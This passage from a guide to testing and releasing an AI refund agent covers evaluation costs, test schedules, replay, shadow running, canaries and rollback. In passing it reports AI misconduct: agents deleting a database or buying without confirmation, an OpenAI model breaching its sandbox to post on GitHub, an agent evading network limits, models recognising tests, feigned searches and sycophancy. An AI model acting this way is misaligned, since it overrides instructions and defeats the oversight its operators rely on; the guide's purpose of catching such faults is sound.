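The buyer still has to choose a point on the frontier. Each additional percentage point of success saves the shop 5 cents in staff time per request, so moving from B to A adds 25 cents to the cost of each request but saves about 93 cents in staff time.

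*AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Princeton researchers, argued for such comparisons. According to the summary in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), simple agents did at least as well as several elaborate ones on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, at a fiftieth of the cost. Leaderboards that listed only accuracy had made the elaborate agents look like progress.

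*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's later leaderboard, which includes cost. It covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. A shared harness recorded every model call and its cost, and it spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. The most expensive model was on the frontier of cost and accuracy in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it in seven, but its accuracy was sometimes low, since a cheap enough agent can be on the frontier without being much use.

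Paying for more reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy stayed the same or fell at the higher reasoning setting. Each configuration ran only once per task, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, but a large, general benefit would very likely have shown up.

On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and another cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two points. The two combinations used different models as well as different harnesses, but Kapoor and colleagues present the cost gap as an effect of the harness. Exgentic, a separate comparison that Hugging Face cites, found that costs varied 33-fold across agent configurations on identical tasks.

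The rankings also depend on prices. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens, but in only one when they plotted it against dollars. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, a drop large enough to change the plot. The researchers don't rank agents by speed, because running so many at once causes delays that ordinary users wouldn't see. For the same reason, the shop should measure waiting times in a separate test at normal load.

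All nine models are now old. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol the same score as GPT-6 Astra, 57, at about 15% of the cost per task. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65. It averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task, according to O’Shei's (2026) blog post *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, which is based on Artificial Analysis' data. Fable 5.2 has the same prices for new input and output as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model, so a price list alone is a poor guide to the cost of a task.

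These scores come from an Artificial Analysis (2026) index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. Many of its tasks are far longer than a refund request, so the shop can use the index to pick two or three candidates but has to measure their costs on its own tasks.

### What evaluations cost

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the costs of more than 200 evaluations from the Princeton leaderboard. The first three rows of this table show the cost of running every task once, and the last two come from Hugging Face and from Kapoor and colleagues.

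| Evaluation | Typical cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, 50 tasks | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA, 165 tasks | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | $163 | $1,600 |
| PaperBench, 20 research papers to reproduce | About $9,500 | – |
| Whole Princeton leaderboard | About $40,000 | – |

The τ-bench median is $0.44 per task, close to the refund agent's $0.40, which makes sense because both agents hold short customer-service conversations. Repeating every run eight times would raise the cost of the whole leaderboard to about $320,000.

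Grading can cost more than running the agent. For PaperBench, Hugging Face puts the agent's runs at about $8,000 and a small judge model at $1,320. A stronger judge, OpenAI's o1, would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total. The shop's $0.40 covers only the agent, so its evaluation budget must also cover the judge model and the simulated customer.

High cost estimates often assume long runs. Bhardwaj estimates that one regression check could cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each and $5 to $15 per run, but Bhardwaj's own experiments cost about 3 cents per run. At the shop's $0.40 per run, the same check would cost $2,000, which is still too much to spend on every prompt change.

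### Ways to spend less

The safest way to save money is to start with checks that cost almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a set of τ-bench runs, then had to discard the results because they found that the harness's prompt included examples from the benchmark. Searching the prompt for text from the test tasks before the runs would have caught this. A noisy cheap check may reject a good version, so an early test should stop a version only for clear failures.

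Stopping a test early when the answer is obvious saves runs but gives a less precise estimate of the success rate. The shop can stop early to reject a bad prompt, but it needs the full number of runs to forecast how many requests will fail.

Another option is to run fewer tasks. Ndzomga keeps only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, can't help rank them. A task with pass rate p gives information about an agent's ability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks and preserved the ranking of agents well.

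The smaller task sets preserved agents' rankings much better than their scores. When Ndzomga tested agents whose harness was absent from the earlier data, the best selection method for each benchmark still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly. But the smaller sets predicted only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% in the easiest test. The filter also needs results from five to ten agents on the full set before it can choose tasks.

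For the refund agent, the saving isn't worth the lost coverage. Routine refunds are 70% of the traffic, but the filter would probably drop most of them from the test set because nearly every agent passes them. A new fault in them would go unnoticed, and the shop couldn't calculate its 88.5% forecast from the smaller set. A full pass costs $40, and the filter would save less than $30 of that. A company that compares dozens of agents on long coding tasks has more to gain from it.

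Recorded runs can also save money, because the shop can apply a new rule or judge model to old trajectories without running the agent again. A changed agent still needs new runs. Sharing results between organisations could save more, because many pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks. Hugging Face argues for publishing full results in a shared format. Ndzomga's study, for example, relies on task-by-task results that two leaderboards had published.

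### A timetable for the refund agent

| When | Test | Runs | Cost of runs | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Tool contracts | 0 | None | Every test passes |
| Every change | 30 regression tasks, three times each | 90 | $36 | No unverified payment, and no task fails more than once |
| Every night | All 100 tasks, once each | 100 | $40 | The score is in its usual range, and somebody has read the new failures |
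| Before a release | All 100 tasks, eight times each | 800 | $320 | Each group of tasks meets a limit set in advance |
| Before a release | Four fault types, two runs of each task | 800 | $320 | No double payments, and no false claims that a refund went through |
| Before a release | Hostile inputs | Varies | Varies | No known attack works, and the limits on payments hold |
| Before a release | Human reading | 0 | None | Clerks find no serious fault that the graders missed |

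The contract tests come first because a broken tool would spoil every later result. They need no model, so the shop can run them as often as it likes. It can also replay its reference solutions through the graders at this stage and run the script that imitates a hijacked agent.

The regression suite needs a rule that allows for chance failures, because at least one of its 90 runs is likely to fail even when nothing has changed. At a 99% success rate per task, the chance that any of the 30 tasks fails two or more of its three runs is only about 1%, so two failures on the same task are a good reason to stop. This rule catches a task that the change has broken completely, but if one task's success rate falls to 70%, the rule catches it only 22% of the time. The nightly and release tests are meant to catch smaller drops.

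On a fixed set of 100 tasks, the example agent's score for a single night also has a standard error of about 3.5 points from random variation between runs alone. If nothing changes for a week, averaging the seven nightly runs reduces the standard error to 1.3 points. Nightly runs are also the scheduled check for provider updates.

The eight runs before a release can detect a drop of about five points if the shop has eight runs of the current version to compare them with. It can reuse those from the last release if neither the provider nor the test environment has changed. Detecting a two-point drop would take 48 runs of every task, which would cost $1,920 per version. The pre-release runs should come before the fault tests, because the shop can't judge the effect of a fault until it knows how the agent does without one.

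Each fault type gets 200 runs, though the fault won't occur in all of them. A payment timeout can't affect the 30 forbidden requests unless the agent wrongly tries to pay, so at most 140 of those runs test it properly. That is enough to estimate how the agent handles payment timeouts overall, but two runs per task are too few to learn much about any one request.

Tests with hostile inputs come next, since an agent that can't complete ordinary tasks may resist attacks only because it is unable to carry them out. Running fifty known attacks ten times each would cost $200. The larger expense is having two engineers spend a week devising new attacks.

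The clerks read last, using trajectories the shop has already paid for. If reading one run costs as much staff time as handling a failed request, two clerks reading 130 runs each will cost $1,300, twice as much as the clean and faulty runs together. That expense makes sense only for a version that has passed every other test. Anthropic also recommends reading a sample of trajectories every week. A few from the nightly runs would be enough, and reading them could reveal a broken grader before the clerks start.

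The cheapest order depends on how often each test rejects a version as well as on its price, so an expensive test that rejects most versions could belong before a cheaper one. If a test costs c and rejects a version with probability q, and the tests reject versions independently, the cheapest order starts with the lowest c/q. Suppose the $36 suite rejects one version in five and the $320 test one in ten. Running the suite first costs 36 + 0.8 × 320 = $292 on average, and the opposite order costs 320 + 0.9 × 36 = $352.

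In a month with 40 changes, 30 nights and two releases, the regression, nightly, clean and faulty runs cost $3,920 in total. That is almost as much as the $4,000 cost of running the agent on 10,000 real requests. At that volume, each percentage point of success rate is worth $500 a month, so preventing a few regressions could pay for the tests.

A shop with 1,000 requests a month should test less often. Running the full set weekly instead of nightly would save about $1,000 a month, but a provider's update could go unnoticed for a week. If the update lowered the success rate by ten points, about 25 more requests would fail in that week, costing $125 in staff time plus any wrong refunds. The contract tests should still run on every change, because they cost almost nothing at any volume.

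## Releasing an agent in stages

A new version of the refund agent can pass every test in the shop's timetable and still fail with real customers. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents had looked capable in internal assessments. The shop can limit this kind of damage by widening the agent's permissions in steps and checking the evidence from each step before taking the next.

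### What tests before release leave open

The shop drew its tasks from a past month of requests, so they can't include complaints about a product it starts selling next month. New models can also fail in ways that older ones didn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company first tried in limited use by its own staff. In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, and OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour.

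Rare failures are a matter of arithmetic. If a severe failure has probability p in each run, then n independent runs will all be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Suppose the shop has grown and now gets 10,000 refund requests a day:

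| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $0.40 a run | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $120 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,200 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $12,000 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $120,000 | 1 every ten days |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 4,700 runs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

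The runs also have to be independent and resemble real traffic. Running 100 tasks thirty times each gives 3,000 runs but only 100 different requests. If something in the request triggers the failure, such as a foreign postcode, 100 requests without a failure rule out only triggers that occur in more than about 3% of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

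A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when the company was evaluating it. Tests can be easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to reveal most of the tests. The shop's made-up orders might look just as artificial.

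### Five stages for the refund agent

| Stage | What the agent may do | Main measure | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded requests | Use simulated tools | Rate of each known fault | No rate rises above its limit | A new severe fault appears |
| Shadow running | Read live data, but pay and write to nobody | Disagreements with the current version | Clerks prefer the new version's decisions at least as often | It tries to pay without an identity check |
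| Human approval | Propose refunds for a clerk to release | Proposals the clerks reject | 3,000 proposals contain no severe error | A severe error appears |
| Canary release | Pay up to $50 to 1% of customers, then 10% | Complaints, compared with the current version | Complaints stay within the limit | Complaints rise, or one severe violation occurs |
| Wider release | Pay up to $50 to any customer, within a daily total | The same, on all traffic | – | The same |

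The thresholds are examples. The shop should set its own before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a month on a new version will find reasons to excuse a near miss.

### Replaying recorded requests

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well replayed traffic predicts a model's behaviour in use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next reply. The same grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real traffic. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

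When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is close to chance.

For GPT-5.4, the replay's predicted rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The replay also underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the actual figure was 35.2.

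The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real service, not from changes in what people asked. The shop could easily make a similar mistake by replaying Tuesday's complaint about the cracked kettle against Friday's database. Order 1187 would already have a refund, so a good agent would decline to pay. Each replay needs the database as it was when the customer wrote.

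Agents that call many tools are harder to replay, because the new version may make calls that the old one never made. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's staff used its coding agent. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. With no extra resources for the imitating model, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services. OpenAI has since included a forecast of this kind in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

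The rule of three still applies to replay. Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million.

### Shadow running and human approval

In *shadow running*, the new version receives a copy of each live request while the current version deals with the customer. The harness discards the new version's messages and sends its payments to a stand-in service. The shop can therefore test the new version on this week's requests, including those about the new product, without affecting the customers who sent them.

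The clerks can start with the requests that the two versions decide differently. If the versions disagree on 60 of 1,000 requests, reading those 60 shows which version does better, though both may have made the same errors on the other 940.

Shadow running works poorly for long conversations. Suppose the current version asks for a photo of the kettle, while the new one would have asked for the order number. The customer sends a photo, and from then on the new version is in a conversation it would never have had. The shop should compare the two versions only up to the point where they diverge.

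In the human-approval stage, the agent talks to the customer and prepares the refund, and a clerk releases or rejects it. This stage is good for collecting the 3,000 clean requests needed under the rule of three, because the conversations are real and a clerk can stop a bad payment. If a clerk takes one minute per decision, 3,000 decisions take 50 hours.

The clerks will miss some errors, especially after approving hundreds of good proposals in a row. The shop can measure this by planting wrong proposals that pay nobody even if a clerk approves them. If the clerks stop 45 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 90%. If they then reject 18 of 1,000 real proposals, the agent probably made about 20 errors, two of which reached customers.

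A team can also phase out human approval. For example, a clinic that lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions might have a physician approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower the bound to 0.6%. Those bounds are weak assurances for medicine in general, but they are easier to accept if the system can choose only from a short list of skin creams, because that limits the harm a wrong choice can do. A $50 cap similarly limits the harm the refund agent can do.

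OpenAI also moves its own models through stages, which *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, a model moves to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. During research, the model stays in a sandbox without internet access. Staff can then use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts the model set off during staff use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

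The amount of access matters more here than the number of users. A model that can edit the company's own code could do more harm when used by only a few thousand employees than when used by most customers. The shop should likewise treat a new permission, such as permission to issue larger refunds, as a new release, even when the agent hasn't changed.

### How long a canary takes

A *canary release* gives the new version to a small share of real customers before everyone gets it. The name comes from the canaries miners once carried to warn them of poisonous gas.

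Suppose 2% of refund requests normally lead to a complaint, and the shop wants to notice if the new version doubles that to 4%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

requests. The time this takes depends on the share of traffic that goes to the new version. So does the loss if the new version has a gross fault, such as paying every routine refund twice, and nobody notices for eight hours overnight:

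| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Time to reach 1,140 | Double payments in eight hours | Loss at $42 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | About 11 days | 23 | $980 |
| 10% | 1,000 | Just over 1 day | 233 | $9,800 |

A smaller canary doesn't reduce the harm from a subtle fault. At either share, the shop needs 1,140 requests to detect the rise in complaints, and the fault causes about 23 extra complaints before then. A smaller canary does help with sudden, obvious faults, because fewer customers encounter them before somebody reacts. The shop can get most of both benefits by starting at 1% for a day and then moving to 10%. On that first day, it has a 95% chance of catching an obvious fault that affects 3% of requests.

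The equal groups are also somewhat wasteful. The current version still handles most of the traffic, and comparing the canary with all of it requires no extra requests. The new version then needs only about 760 requests, which takes just under eight days at 1% of traffic.

In practice the canary takes longer, because complaints arrive late. A customer may take several days to notice that her refund hasn't come. If the new version keeps 10% of the traffic for a week while the shop waits for complaints, it will handle 7,000 requests instead of 1,140. The shop could drop it back to 1% during the wait. Some faults also take time to appear, like the one in Claude Code that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour.

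Both versions have to run at the same time, because comparing this week's complaints with last month's would mix the effect of the new version with the effects of a sale or a postal strike. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next, although prompt changes during that time may explain part of this. The shop should also assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, so that someone who writes twice gets the same agent both times.

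Complaints can't reveal every fault. A customer who receives $48 instead of $42 is unlikely to complain, so the shop also needs to compare the average refund and have clerks read a random sample.

A live comparison can miss a fault that users like, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in the usual tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished. A larger trial would not have exposed the problem, because it would still have measured how much users liked the responses.

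### What a reversal can't undo

The shop can send traffic back to the old version in a few seconds if it has kept that version running, but if the payment service has already sent $42 to the wrong person, the shop has to ask for it back or accept the loss. Restoring an earlier copy of the database would make things worse, because it would erase the record of the refund and let the agent pay it again.

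OpenAI had the same problem with the results that its model published on GitHub. The company quickly closed the submission, but other benchmark participants had already seen the method, and they used it in their own entries.

The shop can make some payments reversible by holding each one for an hour before sending it. If the shop returns to the old version of the agent, it can cancel every payment still in the queue. The tool's reply has to change from "paid" to "scheduled", or the agent will tell customers that a payment has been sent when it hasn't. Every refund record should include the version that made it, so that staff can find the affected customers. Conversations still open when the shop switches back should go to a person, since the old version would otherwise have to deal with promises the new version made.

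People are often the slowest part of a rollback. 日本時事新聞 describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during a training task and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody still has to give the order. For a few unmistakable faults, such as a payment without an identity check, the shop should have code switch off the new version before people investigate.

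### Averages and hard limits

Suppose the new version raises the share of requests handled correctly from 88.5% to 90%. At 10,000 requests a day, it makes 150 fewer failures, which saves $750 a day in staff time. But in one request out of 1,000, the new version also pays $42 to someone whose identity it hasn't checked, which costs $420 a day. On average, the shop still saves $330 a day.

It should still refuse the release. The average of ten bad payments a day comes from customers who weren't trying to exploit the gap, and the number could rise quickly once a thief finds it. The payments may also go to people who have taken over someone else's account, and the saving in staff time doesn't benefit the owners of those accounts.

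A release rule should therefore have two parts that both have to hold:

- The average results meet their targets. For example, the success rate is no lower than the current version's, and complaints haven't risen.
- The number of severe violations is zero for each kind on a short list, such as payments without an identity check, double payments and disclosure of another customer's address.

Rabanser and colleagues likewise make it a hard constraint that none of their safety measures get worse. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, so an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs scores 0.99, even though at the shop's volume that means 100 catastrophes a day. Limiting the number of violations is safer than setting a limit on the score.

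A canary can finish with no violations even if the new version occasionally breaks a hard limit. A version that makes an unverified payment once in 1,000 requests has about a 32% chance of handling 1,140 requests without making one. After the release, code therefore has to keep applying the hard limits to every live trajectory.

Some warnings, such as the testers' unease about GPT-4o, will never fit a numerical rule. OpenAI has since said it will let such concerns block a launch even when the figures look good. The shop could let its senior refund clerk block a launch on the same grounds.

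### Monitoring and the return of failures as tasks

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests turns up about once a day at full traffic, but ruling it out beforehand would have taken 30,000 test runs. The shop can find many of its rarest faults at this stage by monitoring complaints, handovers to staff, tool errors and the total refunded each hour, while clerks continue to read a random sample.

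Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the practices of older engineering fields to this work. They warn that incident reports can't give a failure rate without a record of how much the system was used. Twelve double payments in a week would be an alarming 1 in 58 requests during a 1% canary with 700 requests, but only 1 in 5,800 at full traffic. Even then, they would break the shop's hard limit.

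Pan and colleagues also want every incident to lead to a recorded cause and a correction. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. After seeing the failures in staff use, it paused access, built new tests from them, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then resumed limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

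To turn a live failure into a task, the shop removes the customer's details, rebuilds the database as it was, and writes down the correct outcome. An engineer should then run the task several times with the faulty version, because the failure may not recur every time. If that version fails in 3 of 10 runs, a repaired version needs at least nine clean runs to make luck an unlikely explanation, since at that failure rate the faulty version would pass nine in a row about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). The shop then adds the task to the regression suite but not to the weighted set used for the 88.5% forecast.

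Evidence from live use also goes out of date when the model, documents or tools change, as Pan and colleagues point out. If the shop moves to a new payment provider, the 3,000 clean approvals are no longer strong evidence about payments, and the agent should go back to proposing refunds for a clerk to release.
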